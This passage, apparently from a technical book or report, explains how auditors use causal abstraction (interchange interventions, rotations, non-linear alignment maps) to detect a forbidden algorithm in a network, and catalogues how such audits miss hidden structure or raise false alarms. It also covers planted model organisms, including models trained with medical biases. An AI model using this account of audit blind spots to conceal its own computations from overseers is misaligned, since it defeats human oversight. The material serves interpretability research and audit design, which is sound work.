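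The score is the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps after which the suspect gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If the IIA is 1 across all possible swaps between inputs, the algorithm describes the suspect perfectly, as far as such swaps can show. Geiger and colleagues use a lower score to measure how closely the algorithm fits, and they compare it with the scores of rival algorithms.

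### Swapping parts of the toy

Suppose again that the planner adds an extra train exactly when riders switch, and count any output above ½ as adding one. The four kinds of day make 16 pairs of a base and a source. After a successful swap, the output should equal *p* on the source day. In 8 of the pairs, *p* is the same on both days, so the output is right even if nothing is swapped. An IIA of 0.5 is therefore no evidence.

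In Code 2, swapping either unit alone fails. For example, if the base day has no delays and the source day has a delay only on line B, swapping the first unit leaves the activations at (0, 0). The output is 0, but the algorithm predicts 1. Swapping either unit alone gives the right output for 11 of the 16 pairs, but for only 4 of the 8 pairs in which *p* differs.

Rotating the layer by 45° gives the coordinates (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/√2 and (*h*₂ − *h*₁)/√2. The first measures how far the activations lie along the direction (1, 1). Swapping this coordinate replaces the base day's sum, which is *p*, with the source day's, so all 16 pairs give the correct output. If only line A is late on the base day and neither line is late on the source day, the swap turns (1, 0) into (½, −½). The second unit can't normally produce a negative number, but the next layer only adds the two units, so it still gets the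 correct result, 0.

Code 4's oversized unit, 10*a*, which distorted the RSA and CKA results, makes no difference here. Swapping *p* gives an IIA of 1, while swapping 10*a* gives 0.5 because it leaves every output unchanged. A unit that computed *p* but had no connections to the next layer would also score 0.5, so if the ban covers information the network could easily start using, an auditor still needs a probe.

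### The hierarchical equality experiment

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a task from psychology. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, the answer is yes for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and no for (A, B, C, C). They represented each object by a random list of numbers and trained a network with three hidden layers until it made no mistakes, even on objects it had never seen.

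They then tested three algorithms that all solve the task. The first computes whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. The second computes whether the left pair matches, then does everything else in one step. The third stores the first object and does all the work in the last step. The table gives the best IIA for each algorithm; chance is about 0.5.

| Algorithm | DAS: layers 1, 2, 3 | Groups of neighbouring units: layers 1, 2, 3 |
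|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00, 0.67, 0.53 | 0.60, 0.56, 0.52 |
| Left equality | 0.99, 0.65, 0.50 | 0.64, 0.64, 0.57 |
| First object | 0.52, 0.55, 0.52 | 0.50, 0.51, 0.54 |

The DAS scores are slightly inflated, because they come from the same pairs that trained the rotation and each is the best of several attempts. The difference in the first layer is still very large. The network computes the two equalities there, but a search through groups of units would have missed them. Assigning whole units to match the learned rotation as closely as possible gave a score of only 0.73.

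DAS was also fast, taking 502 seconds to search one layer. Geiger and colleagues estimated that trying every group of 16 units in a layer of 32 would take 600 million seconds, or about 19 years.

An auditor who looked only at the third layer would have missed both equalities, which the network had computed in the first layer. Presumably the network had already combined them into its answer by the third. The size of the swapped part mattered less than the choice of layer. In a layer of 16 units, swapping one coordinate for each equality gave an IIA of 0.88, swapping two gave 0.97, and swapping eight gave 1.00.

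The left equality could also have scored high if the swapped part only stored the objects and later layers compared them. To check this, Geiger and colleagues learned a second rotation inside that part and used it to look for the first object. The IIA was at most 0.51, so the part held the result of the comparison, not the first object.

They also ran DAS on untrained networks that could only guess the answer. The search could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was much larger than the 16-number input, because a large random layer gives the search more to exploit. So it makes sense for an auditor to run the same search on an untrained network of the suspect's size and compare its IIA with the suspect's.

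### What the auditor must supply

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then looks for it in the network. The auditor therefore has to write down the forbidden algorithm, including how its variables affect the output. For a real planner, the auditor must write that riders switch when exactly one line is late, and also predict what the timetable would look like if they did. For a model of human psychology, a manageable piece to write down might be the part that tracks what each person has seen.

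The inputs must vary the forbidden variable and, as in the other tests, distinguish it from rival variables. If the sample contained only days with no delays and days when only line A was late, swapping the first unit of Code 2 would succeed on every pair, even though that unit does not respond when only line B is late.

The auditor also has to choose a layer and the number of coordinates to swap. In the toy example, where *p* alone determines the output, swapping a whole layer always succeeds because the planner then outputs its answer for the source day. An algorithm with more variables is a harder test, since the swap must change one variable without changing the others. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a version that learns the number of coordinates along with the rotation, and applied it to the language model Alpaca.

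Full rotations are also hard to learn in large networks because they have so many adjustable numbers. Geiger and colleagues calculated that a full rotation of one layer of BERT, covering every token in the text at once, would have 15.4 billion. But the auditor needs to find only the *k* directions that will be swapped. Finding two directions in a layer of 512 units takes about 1,000 adjustable numbers instead of about 260,000. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses this shortcut to study how the language model Llama calculates with cyclic concepts.

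### Tracking beliefs in large language models

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) is the application of causal abstraction most relevant to a ban on modelling minds. Prakash and colleagues studied how three language models, with 14, 70 and 405 billion weights, keep track of what people believe. They wrote short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, without seeing what the other does. The model must then say what one character believes a container holds.

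The proposed algorithm labels each character, container and drink as first or second in the story. It uses the labels of the character and container in the question to find the right drink's label, then uses that label to look up the drink's name.

To test the last step, they replaced the activations at the end of a base story's prompt with those from a source story. In their example, the correct answer is coffee in the base story and tea in the source story, which introduces the characters in the opposite order and uses new drinks. If the source activations contain the drink's name, the model's answer should change to tea. If the activations contain only the label "first", the model should look up the first drink in the base story and answer beer.

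In the model with 70 billion weights, swaps at layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to beer, and swaps after layer 56 changed it to tea in all 80 cases. Beer is the more striking result because it is not the correct answer to either story, so copying the source story's answer could not have produced it. The proposed algorithm does predict beer.

Other stories included a sentence stating whether one character could watch the other. Swapping that sentence's activations at layers 10 to 23 could change the answer from "unknown" to the drink the character would have seen.

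Prakash and colleagues hope that work like this will let people detect such reasoning by examining a model's internal activity. Their method is close to what an auditor of a psychology ban would need, although it selected the relevant directions from a fixed set instead of learning a rotation. But the stories followed simple templates, and all 80 cases were ones the model answered correctly. It is also debatable whether the structure they found is a model of minds. Labelling things as first or second is a general way of keeping track of them, and Prakash and colleagues expect the same mechanism to be useful for many other tasks, so an auditor would have to decide whether the ban covers such a general mechanism.

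A search can also find almost nothing. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry, the digit passed from one column to the next, in two versions of a language model solving four-digit problems. It used pairs of problems in which changing the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. On new problems, swapping the supposed carry between the two problems in a pair produced the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. Perhaps neither version relies much on a carry, or perhaps they store it somewhere else or in a form that no rotation can isolate. An auditor who got the same result could not tell whether the network lacked the forbidden algorithm or the search had missed it.

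### The variable or the map

In another experiment, Geiger and colleagues studied a version of BERT that decides whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differ by a single word, as in "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". The candidate variable was whether the differing word in the first sentence implies its replacement in the second, as "taxi" implies "car". DAS found this variable in the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, with an IIA of 1.00.

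But they could also swap the identity of a single word within the swapped part, with an IIA of up to 0.98. That part held a record of both words, which the later layers could compare, although it had seemed to hold the relation between them.

Code 3 presents the same difficulty in its simplest form, because it is only a copy of the delay reports. Swapping *a* alone or *b* alone gives the right output for 8 of the 16 pairs, no better than swapping nothing. Now suppose the auditor uses a non-linear alignment map,

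(*a*, *b*) → (*a* XOR *b*, *b*),

where XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The new first coordinate is therefore *p*. The map is invertible, because applying XOR to *p* and *b* gives back *a*.

Suppose both lines are late on the base day and only line A is late on the source day. The map turns the base day's (1, 1) into (0, 1) and the source day's (1, 0) into (1, 0). Replacing the base day's first coordinate with the source day's gives (1, 1), which the inverse map turns into (0, 1), the delay report for a day when only line B is late. The later layers then correctly output that riders switch. The output is also correct for every other pair, so the IIA is 1.

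But the map computed *p*, not this layer. After the swap, the inverse map produced a delay report with the desired value of *p*, and the later layers computed *p* again from that report. The auditor could have done the same with the raw inputs. Looking for *a* inside the swapped part wouldn't expose the problem either, because that part contains only *p*.

Allowing only rotations doesn't always prevent this. If the layer above Code 3 computes Code 2, its units depend only on *a* − *b*, so swapping the component along (1, −1) also succeeds on all 16 pairs. If the later layers instead compute *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, no rotation with a single swapped coordinate succeeds on all 16 pairs. The Code 3 layer is the same in both planners, so the result depends on how the later layers use it.

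More powerful alignment maps make the problem much worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any algorithm and any network that solve the same task, some alignment map will fit the algorithm to the network. An auditor who gets a perfect score therefore still has to determine whether the forbidden variable was in the layer or only in the map.

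## When causal abstraction gives the wrong answer

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

The XOR map for Code 3 is a simple case of what Sutter and colleagues proved in general. Their theorem covers any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

1. Someone could list the possible inputs one after another, as is the case for texts and digital images.
2. Every layer has different activations for different inputs.
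3. For each possible output, every layer has some activations that make that output the clear winner.
4. The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

If all five hold, some alignment map gives an IIA of 1 across all swaps between inputs.

The proof in effect builds a lookup table. Suppose the planner uses Code 3, and number the four kinds of day from 1 to 4. Choose a map that turns the activations for day 2 into (2, 2), those for day 3 into (3, 3), and so on, so that each coordinate identifies the whole day. Swapping the first coordinate from day 2 into day 3 gives (2, 3). No real day produces this pair, so the inverse map can turn it into any unused activations, including ones that produce the output the algorithm predicts for this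 swap. There are only 12 such mixed pairs, and the layer has endless unused activations for each output, so the construction works for every algorithm that agrees with the planner on ordinary days.

Codes 1 and 2 break the second condition because each has the same activations for two different kinds of day. Large language models probably don't have the protection that comes from breaking this condition. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly meets it, and they cite evidence that trained networks come close to meeting it.

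If the map is unrestricted, an auditor can conclude from a perfect IIA only that the network and the algorithm give the same answers, which the auditor could have checked without examining the network's internals.

### What trained maps can fit

An auditor has to find the map by training it, and training might never produce a lookup table. To see what it does produce, Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps, which were small invertible neural networks. They first repeated the hierarchical equality experiment. With rotations, the two equalities were again easy to find in the first layer and hard to find in the third. With non-linear maps, the IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it no longer indicated where the network computes the equalities. The most powerful maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on untrained networks with random weights, where chance is about 50%.

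In another experiment, networks received three pairs of objects and had to determine whether the objects matched in the middle pair and in at least one outer pair. One algorithm for this task checks whether the first and middle pairs both match, checks whether the middle and last pairs both match, and then checks whether either result is true. A second algorithm checks the middle pair, checks whether either outer pair matches, and combines the two results. The researchers trained one network to hold the first algorithm's variables in its second layer and another to hold the second algorithm's, so they knew which algorithm each network contained.

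At that layer, rotations gave the planted algorithm a perfect score in both networks, while the algorithm that was not planted scored about 0.75 in one and 0.65 in the other. Non-linear maps gave both algorithms almost perfect scores in both networks, so an auditor who used them would have reported each network for an algorithm it did not contain.

The results were worse for language models. Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia models, with 31 million to 410 million weights, on naming the recipient in a sentence. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. Non-linear maps aligned all four models perfectly with this algorithm before any training. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the maps could still align them with the algorithm after training, though less accurately. None of these networks meets the fifth condition,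 so false alarms are possible even where the theorem does not apply.

Sutter and colleagues caution that the theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. Building that map takes complete information about the layer and the rest of the network, which they call a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data, or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

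In the hierarchical equality task, a non-linear map trained on 1,000 swaps to find the first object fitted over 99% of them. The same kind of map trained on 1.28 million swaps never got above 55%, even on the swaps it was trained on. It apparently could memorise a thousand cases but not a million. However, the maps for random language models did work on sentences they had not been trained on, and nobody has yet explained why.

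### Parasite features

Causal abstraction can raise false alarms even when only rotations or other linear maps are allowed, although these are too simple to act as lookup tables. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a deliberately absurd algorithm that uses a singular verb if the subject of a sentence is masculine and a plural verb if it is feminine.

We can add a unit to one layer of an ordinary English language model and set it to −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The unit has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves exactly as before. The same layer has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. An alignment map can include a coordinate that lies at 45° to both the new unit and the verb direction. The auditor runs the model on the base sentence "The man next to the counter" and replaces this coordinate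 with its value from "The woman next to the counter". The swap raises the new unit by 1 and also moves the activations by 1 along the verb direction. If that shift is large enough, the model continues with "are". Gender then appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural, although the model never uses gender to choose between them.

A *parasite feature* is a link of this kind, in which the map joins a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. The algebra shows how easily one can arise. Swapping a single coordinate changes the base activations *h*ᵤ to

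*h*ᵤ + (*r*·(*h*ₛ − *h*ᵤ))*w*,

where *r* is the direction along which the swap measures the difference between the two inputs, and *w* is the direction in which it moves the base activations. In a rotation, *r* and *w* are the same. A more general linear map only needs *r*·*w* = 1, so *r* can be the gender direction while *w* points mostly along the verb direction, with as much amplification as necessary.

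Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that a linear map can do this whenever the two groups of inputs are far enough apart compared with the variation within each group. The map's amplification must move the activations across the boundary between "is" and "are" when the genders differ, but not when they are the same. Rotations can also create parasite features, but only under stricter conditions, because they cannot amplify anything.

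Real models have no such added unit, but they have many directions that happen to separate inputs. The researchers tried the absurd algorithm on a Pythia model with a billion weights. Each of their maps combined a rotation with an invertible linear map on two coordinates, which made it only slightly more powerful than a rotation alone. With these maps, swaps in many layers strongly affected the verb, more than they did with rotations alone.

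They repeated the test on two other models. In the best layer of Qwen2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, swaps made with the stronger maps multiplied the odds of the verb form that the algorithm predicts by about 17, compared with about 8 for rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations alone multiplied the odds by about 13, slightly more than the stronger maps did. It is unclear whether those rotations found parasite features, but an auditor can hardly assume that rotations are safe.

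Nobody would mistake this algorithm for a real one, because the model writes "the woman is". Two-digit addition could more easily mislead an auditor. The sum 27 + 64 involves a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so replacing the first problem's carry with the second's should change the answer from 91 to 81. An interpretability benchmark had proposed the carry as a plausible variable. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, gets over 99% of these sums right, but rotations had failed to find the carry in it. The slightly stronger maps found it with high accuracy, so an auditor would naturally conclude that rotations had been too weak.

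Several checks suggest otherwise. The same kind of map could make the supposed carry change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9, and it worked at least 96.6% of the time for every amount. No sensible method of addition has a carry that changes the answer by 7. Deleting the two directions the map had found lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random directions left it at 99.12% on average. The deletion check is weaker than it looks, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

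For the third check, the researchers moved activations to points all over the plane they had found with the map and recorded how the answer changed. Problems with and without a carry formed two separate groups, but both lay in a region where the answer did not change. A swap changed the answer only if it pushed the activations out of this region, at right angles to the line between the groups. When the researchers repeated the check on subject-verb agreement, a genuine feature, singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs and plural subjects in the region that produces plural verbs.

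Llama may still compute a carry in some non-linear form. The checks show only that the high score was poor evidence for one.

### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described a special case of this problem, which they called an *interpretability illusion*. It combines two directions:

*v* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂)/√2.

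The activations differ between inputs along *v*₁, but nothing later in the network responds to *v*₁. The output would respond to changes along *v*₂, but the activations normally don't vary in that direction. A swap along *v* turns the difference along *v*₁ into a change along *v*₂, which affects the output.

Suppose a planner computes *p* in an early layer and sends it to the output, bypassing the layer the auditor is testing. That layer has two units. The first equals *p* but has no outgoing weight, and the second is always 0 but has an outgoing weight of 2. Swapping either unit, or both, doesn't change the output. Now suppose the auditor swaps the coordinate along (1, 1) instead. If riders stay put on the base day and switch on the source day, the layer goes from (0, 0) to (½, ½), the second unit adds 1 to the output, and the planner adds a train. If the days are reversed, the layer goes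 from (1, 0) to (½, −½), and the second unit subtracts 1. All 16 pairs give the correct output, so the IIA is 1 even though the layer normally has no effect on the timetable.

This planner does model riders, so the auditor is wrong only about where it does so. This mistake could still be serious, because developers who removed this layer would leave the forbidden model running.

Makelov and colleagues found a real example in a language model that was supplying a recipient's name. DAS searched a feed-forward block that an earlier analysis had found to contribute almost nothing, and located a direction that seemed to encode the positions of the names. A feed-forward block expands each token's activations into a wider layer and then compresses them again. The compression ignores many directions in the wider layer, so there are many candidates for *v*₁. The researchers expect similar illusions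 in most feed-forward blocks that sit between two components passing a variable along. They don't reject swaps altogether, and they also found a direction in the residual stream that encodes the same variable and passed further tests. They consider illusions less likely there.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that this definition of an illusion is too broad. Even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under it, so a test based on it may reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves accept. Wu and colleagues blamed the illusions seen in practice on how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their swaps, but credited the examples with moving the field forward.

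They argue, in part, that a swap can be genuine even if it changes something later layers ignore. For example, a planner might store *p* in one unit, and the next layer might add that unit to another, ignoring the difference between them. A genuine swap of *p* would then change both the sum and the difference.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues take a position between the two. They think the mistake is joining two causally unrelated directions, whether or not later layers use both. This seems a better criterion but is harder to apply, because somebody has to decide what counts as unrelated. An auditor can use English grammar to decide this for gender and verb number, but would often have no comparable authority to consult for two directions inside a model of human psychology.

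### Several algorithms that fit one network

Even a genuine fit may not be unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows that many algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with several parts of it.

Code 2 is a small example. The algorithm "compute *p*, then add a train if *p* is 1" fits it perfectly after a rotation. The algorithm "compute whether only line A is late, compute whether only line B is late, and add a train if either is true" also fits it perfectly, without a rotation. Swapping the first unit replaces the first variable of this second algorithm, swapping the second unit replaces the second variable, and the output is right for every pair of days.

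The second description mentions only trains, so a developer could offer it as an innocent explanation and cite its perfect IIA as support. The auditor should not accept this, since the forbidden algorithm fits just as well. The common practice of testing a few rival algorithms and choosing the one with the highest score has the same problem. A rival's high score does not rule out the forbidden algorithm, although a low score with simple maps is evidence against the rival.

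### How a search can miss a forbidden algorithm

A search limited to rotations can miss a variable that the network stores in a non-linear form. Researchers have found language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A rotation can sometimes still work for such shapes. A circle lies in a plane, so the auditor can swap both of the plane's coordinates together, but swapping only one would mix up days on opposite sides of the circle.

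Non-linear codes are harder to handle. Sutter and colleagues followed networks through training on the task with three pairs of objects. One algorithm's score under linear maps rose in the last two layers and then fell, while its score under non-linear maps stayed high. They suggest that the networks may have replaced a simple code with a non-linear one. If so, a network could fail an audit that uses linear maps halfway through training and pass the same audit at the end. However, non-linear maps fit almost anything on this task, so the high score is weak evidence that the algorithm was still there.

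Auditors who allow only linear maps may miss non-linear codes, but if they allow arbitrary maps, a match means nothing. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. The similar debate over how powerful a probe should be is also unresolved.

The search can also fail because of how the map is trained. Sutter and colleagues tested five versions of the largest Pythia model, trained from different random starts. One of them learned to supply the recipient's name, yet even a non-linear map could not align it with the algorithm, probably because the researchers had not tuned the map's training well enough. In other runs, the IIA stayed low for thousands of training steps and then suddenly jumped, so an auditor who stopped too early would have missed the alignment.

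Redundancy can also cause a wrong answer. If a network stores the same variable in two places, changing one of them may not change the output. Some language models also have backup components that do nothing until another component changes, and then perform its function. In either case, the auditor may find the right variable, swap it correctly and see no effect.

Causal abstraction also cannot find an algorithm that nobody has written down. A search for the part of a network that tracks what each person has seen would miss a network that predicts people from their habits or moods, even with a better map.

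### Remedies and their costs

Running the same search on a network with random weights reduces false alarms from powerful maps, and it takes little more work than a second search. But if the random network also scores 100%, as randomly initialized Pythia models did, the auditor learns only that this map can't be used to detect the forbidden model.

A random network is probably a poor control for parasite features, since the directions that steer a model's output in a useful way mostly come from training. A better control is to search the suspect network for an algorithm it surely does not use, such as addition with a carry of 7. Hewitt and Liang used random tags as a similar control for probes, and other researchers have since adapted them to causal abstraction. The auditor has to invent a false algorithm that is about as hard to fit as the real one. Even then, a high score for the false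 algorithm does not show that the network lacks the real one. A model that computed a carry would have a direction separating problems with a carry from those without, and a map could link that direction to a change of 7.

An auditor can report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for single units, for rotations and for increasingly powerful non-linear maps. This helps with both false negatives and false positives, because the report includes variables that only a non-linear map can find and shows how powerful a map it took to find them.

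Results from the largest Pythia model show what such a report might look like. The model began to learn the name task around step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before training began, while the linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. This suggests that the linear map was following something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues lean towards that reading but say they cannot justify it formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so the map may have learned part of the task too.

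This takes a moderate amount of computing. For the addition task, training a map for one layer of Llama took 95 minutes on a single graphics processor. The bigger drawback is that the report has to end with a judgement, because there is no theory of how much power is too much. The false carry appeared at almost the smallest possible step beyond a rotation.

**New kinds of input.** A map that memorises can still pass a test on new examples if they resemble the training examples. In the main experiments on the name task, the test sentences were new but used the same names as the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, the non-linear map failed on a random network but still worked perfectly on a trained one. The linear map also did reasonably well on the trained network. Using different names therefore reduces false alarms from maps that memorise,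 and this result is among the most convincing in favour of causal abstraction.

It does not detect a map that has learned a general rule, such as the XOR map for Code 3, which would work on any delay report. Parasite features can also pass it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map so that the topic of a review, food or entertainment, appeared to control whether Llama judged the review positive or negative. On reviews made entirely of new nouns and adjectives, swapping the topic still made the intended judgement about 37 times more likely relative to the other.

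The auditor also needs examples varied enough to hold some kinds out for testing, which may be difficult in a narrow domain. If the network encodes a genuine variable differently for unfamiliar inputs, the test will miss it.

Swapping activations can put a network into a state that no input would produce, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works. Grant, who developed Model Alignment Search, has since studied such states with colleagues. According to Sutter, Yao and colleagues, Grant's team distinguishes harmless cases, in which the unusual part of the state lies in directions that later layers ignore, from pernicious ones, in which it activates a normally inactive pathway.

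An auditor can check whether a swap produces unusual activations by comparing them with those from ordinary inputs. In the toy illusion, the second unit is 0 on every real day and ±½ after a successful swap, so the check would catch it. But a strict check would also reject the genuine swap in Code 2, which gives (½, −½) although neither unit can normally be negative. A strict check therefore reduces false alarms but causes some misses. Checking activations is also less reliable against parasite features than against illusions. The verb direction varies in normal use, so a swap may produce activations that are common in the model, but not for that sentence.

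**Block identifiability.** Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, offer a way to judge a map itself, rather than its results as the methods so far do. Under suitable assumptions, some training methods always recover the same groups of coordinates, called *blocks*, though the order of the blocks and the coordinates inside each one may differ between networks. Mathematicians call this property *block identifiability*.

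In some causal abstractions, each variable in the algorithm has its own block of coordinates. Zaghw and colleagues proved that you can apply an invertible map to each block separately, rearrange the coordinates while keeping track of which block each belongs to, or do both, without breaking any abstraction of this form. Any other change breaks at least one.

Their example of a change that breaks one is the map (*a*, *b*) → (*a* XOR *b*, *b*), which also produced the false alarm on Code 3. Setting *a* to 0 in the original coordinates makes the first new coordinate equal to *b*, because 0 XOR *b* is *b*. In the new coordinates, the auditor is therefore copying one coordinate into another instead of setting a variable to a fixed value. An auditor who knows that *a* and *b* are the right blocks can reject the XOR map for this reason, however well it scores.

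But the theorem takes the blocks as given. If the auditor had started with *p* and *b* as the blocks, the same argument would have rejected the map back to *a* and *b*. To use the theorem against false alarms, an auditor needs separate evidence about which blocks the network uses, which is most of what they were trying to find out.

The theorem may be more useful in practice for carrying a discovery from one network to another. Zaghw and colleagues tested this with small networks that compress artificial data and rebuild it. They found the block for a chosen concept in one network, worked out how to change the concept there, and transferred the change to other networks using maps fitted between the blocks. It worked in all four networks they tried, with errors only slightly larger than the networks' ordinary errors in rebuilding the data. But they had trained ten networks and discarded six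 that rebuilt the data badly, and the networks' design matched the way the data had been generated. Nobody has yet shown that the approach works for a language model.

### What a high or low score entitles an auditor to say

If the map was unrestricted, the auditor can conclude almost nothing about the network's insides from a high IIA. If the map was a rotation and the test swapped only a few coordinates, the auditor can conclude that changing those coordinates changes the output as the forbidden algorithm predicts, at least on inputs like the ones tested. The coordinates must also carry some information about the forbidden variable, because otherwise swapping them could not have produced different outputs. That information may be just a copy of the raw inputs.

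The auditor needs three more results to say that the network itself uses the variable. Nonsense algorithms should score much lower with the same kind of map. Deleting the coordinates should damage the behaviour they supposedly control. On ordinary inputs, without any intervention, the coordinates should already have the values that produce the network's outputs. If all three hold, the case for a forbidden model is strong, although another algorithm may describe the same structure equally well.

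A low IIA shows only that one search, using one kind of map, did not find one particular algorithm in the layers it covered. If non-linear maps also fail after long and careful training, that is somewhat stronger evidence that the algorithm is absent, because such maps usually succeed too easily. Both results are evidence only about the algorithm the auditor wrote down.

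## Designing an audit and measuring how often it misses

Every test described so far can miss a forbidden model or raise a false alarm. Because the tests fail for different reasons, an auditor can benefit from combining them, but then has to measure how often the combination misses a forbidden model.

### Turning the tests into a procedure

The auditor should start by writing down what the ban covers. Of the four meanings of "functionally equivalent", only "playing the same causal role" suits a ban. For the transit planner, the rule might be that no part of the network may play the causal role of *p*, the variable for whether riders switch lines. The auditor must also decide whether the rule covers a structure that the planner computes but does not use. Otherwise readers will disagree about whether a probe that reads *p* from a disconnected unit is a correct detection or a false alarm.

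The auditor next chooses inputs that separate the forbidden variable from the permitted things that usually accompany it. Days with two late lines separate *p* from the number of late lines. A real planner would also have the date, and commuters presumably behave differently on public holidays. The auditor could therefore pair a workday with a holiday that had the same delays but different rider behaviour. Other pairs could have different delays but the same rider behaviour.

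Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) used a similar design in *How to train your model organism*. They trained language models to have medical biases, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, and tested each bias on two sets of cases that differed only in whether the triggering feature was present. Comparing the two sets distinguishes a model with the intended bias, which gives the biased answer often when the feature is present and rarely when it is absent, from a model that gives that answer for every patient.

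The auditor then runs several tests. Suppose two tests each miss 30% of forbidden models and each raise a false alarm on 5% of innocent networks. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of forbidden models, but at least one raises a false alarm on 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of innocent networks. If both tests look for linear directions in the same layer, they will tend to miss the same networks, and the combined miss rate will stay close to 30%. A relearning test complements a linear probe better than a second linear probe would, because it doesn't depend on reading any particular encoding.

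Every hit needs a follow-up interchange intervention on the suspected structure. If this step rejects 80% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the genuine hits, the two independent tests plus the follow-up have a false alarm rate of about 2% and find about 82% of forbidden models, down from 91% without the follow-up.

The auditor should also run the whole procedure on control networks, without knowing which is which, and fix the thresholds before testing the suspect. The controls should include a network with random weights, a planner that models riders, and a planner that does not. The auditor could get the last of these by training a planner on a simulated city where riders never switch lines. Computing *p* would not help that planner, so training would be unlikely to produce it.

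### Counting misses

A planner that the auditor has deliberately trained to model riders is a planted example. Researchers call a language model with a planted behaviour a *model organism*, after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. Auditors measure misses mainly with planted examples, because nobody knows what the test should have found in any other network.

If a test misses a fraction *m* of networks of some kind, the chance that it finds all *n* planted examples of that kind is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Suppose it finds all 60. The largest miss rate that would still give this result 5% of the time satisfies

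(1 − *m*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

With no misses in 60 examples, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 5%. With one miss in 60, that bound rises to 7.7%. To lower it to 1%, the auditor would need 299 examples with no misses.

This calculation assumes that the examples are independent draws from the kind of network the auditor cares about. If the 60 networks contain only 12 different structures, each planted five times, and the test finds either all five copies of a structure or none, then *n* is 12 and the bound is 22%. The bound does not apply to other kinds of structure, however many examples there are.

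Planting also requires building the forbidden model. For pathogen biology, an auditor would probably use a harmless stand-in, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine, but the measured miss rate would then be for medicine, not pathogen biology.

### Planting a known algorithm

The surest way to know what a network computes is to write the computation first. The tool Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the auditor knows where every variable is. But compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two features share the same units. A test could do well on compiled networks by exploiting these differences.

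Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made more realistic examples by training networks to contain a given algorithm. To plant "compute *p*, then choose the timetable" with their method, an auditor would:

1. Choose the part of the network that is to hold *p*.
2. Run the network and the algorithm on pairs of days, swapping that part in the network and *p* in the algorithm.
3. Train the network to give the same output as the algorithm after each swap, and the right output when nothing is swapped.
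4. Swap the other parts too, and penalise any change in the output.

Earlier work had used only the first three steps, which let other parts of the network contribute to the computation. Gupta and colleagues added the fourth step and trained their main networks until every swap of a planted variable had the predicted effect and no swap elsewhere changed the answer. Their collection contains 86 networks, 85 of them based on compiled programs. In one example they plotted, the network's weights were distributed nearly the same way as those of an ordinarily trained network. Sun and Toneva used the same technique to make the hundred variants of each of their hand-coded networks.

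These networks can settle comparisons between circuit-finding methods that were previously unclear. ACDC removes connections one at a time and discards those that hardly affect the output, while subnetwork probing learns which parts to keep. The two methods had seemed about equally good when researchers judged them on circuits that people had found by hand, but ACDC was clearly better on 16 planted networks (*p* ≈ 0.0004).

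The planting method may have favoured ACDC, though. Some of the competing methods rely on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, and the gradients in the planted networks were unusually small. Gupta and colleagues suspect that training the networks to respond perfectly to swaps caused this. Causal abstraction would have an even clearer advantage, because it tests a network with the same swaps used to plant the algorithm. An auditor who measured its miss rate on these networks would therefore underestimate it.

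The networks are also small, and each performs only one task. A planner is harder to treat this way because its other parts must affect the timetable. The fourth step would penalise those parts for carrying information about track layouts or driver shifts, unless the auditor had also written that information into the algorithm.

### Auditing language models with planted properties

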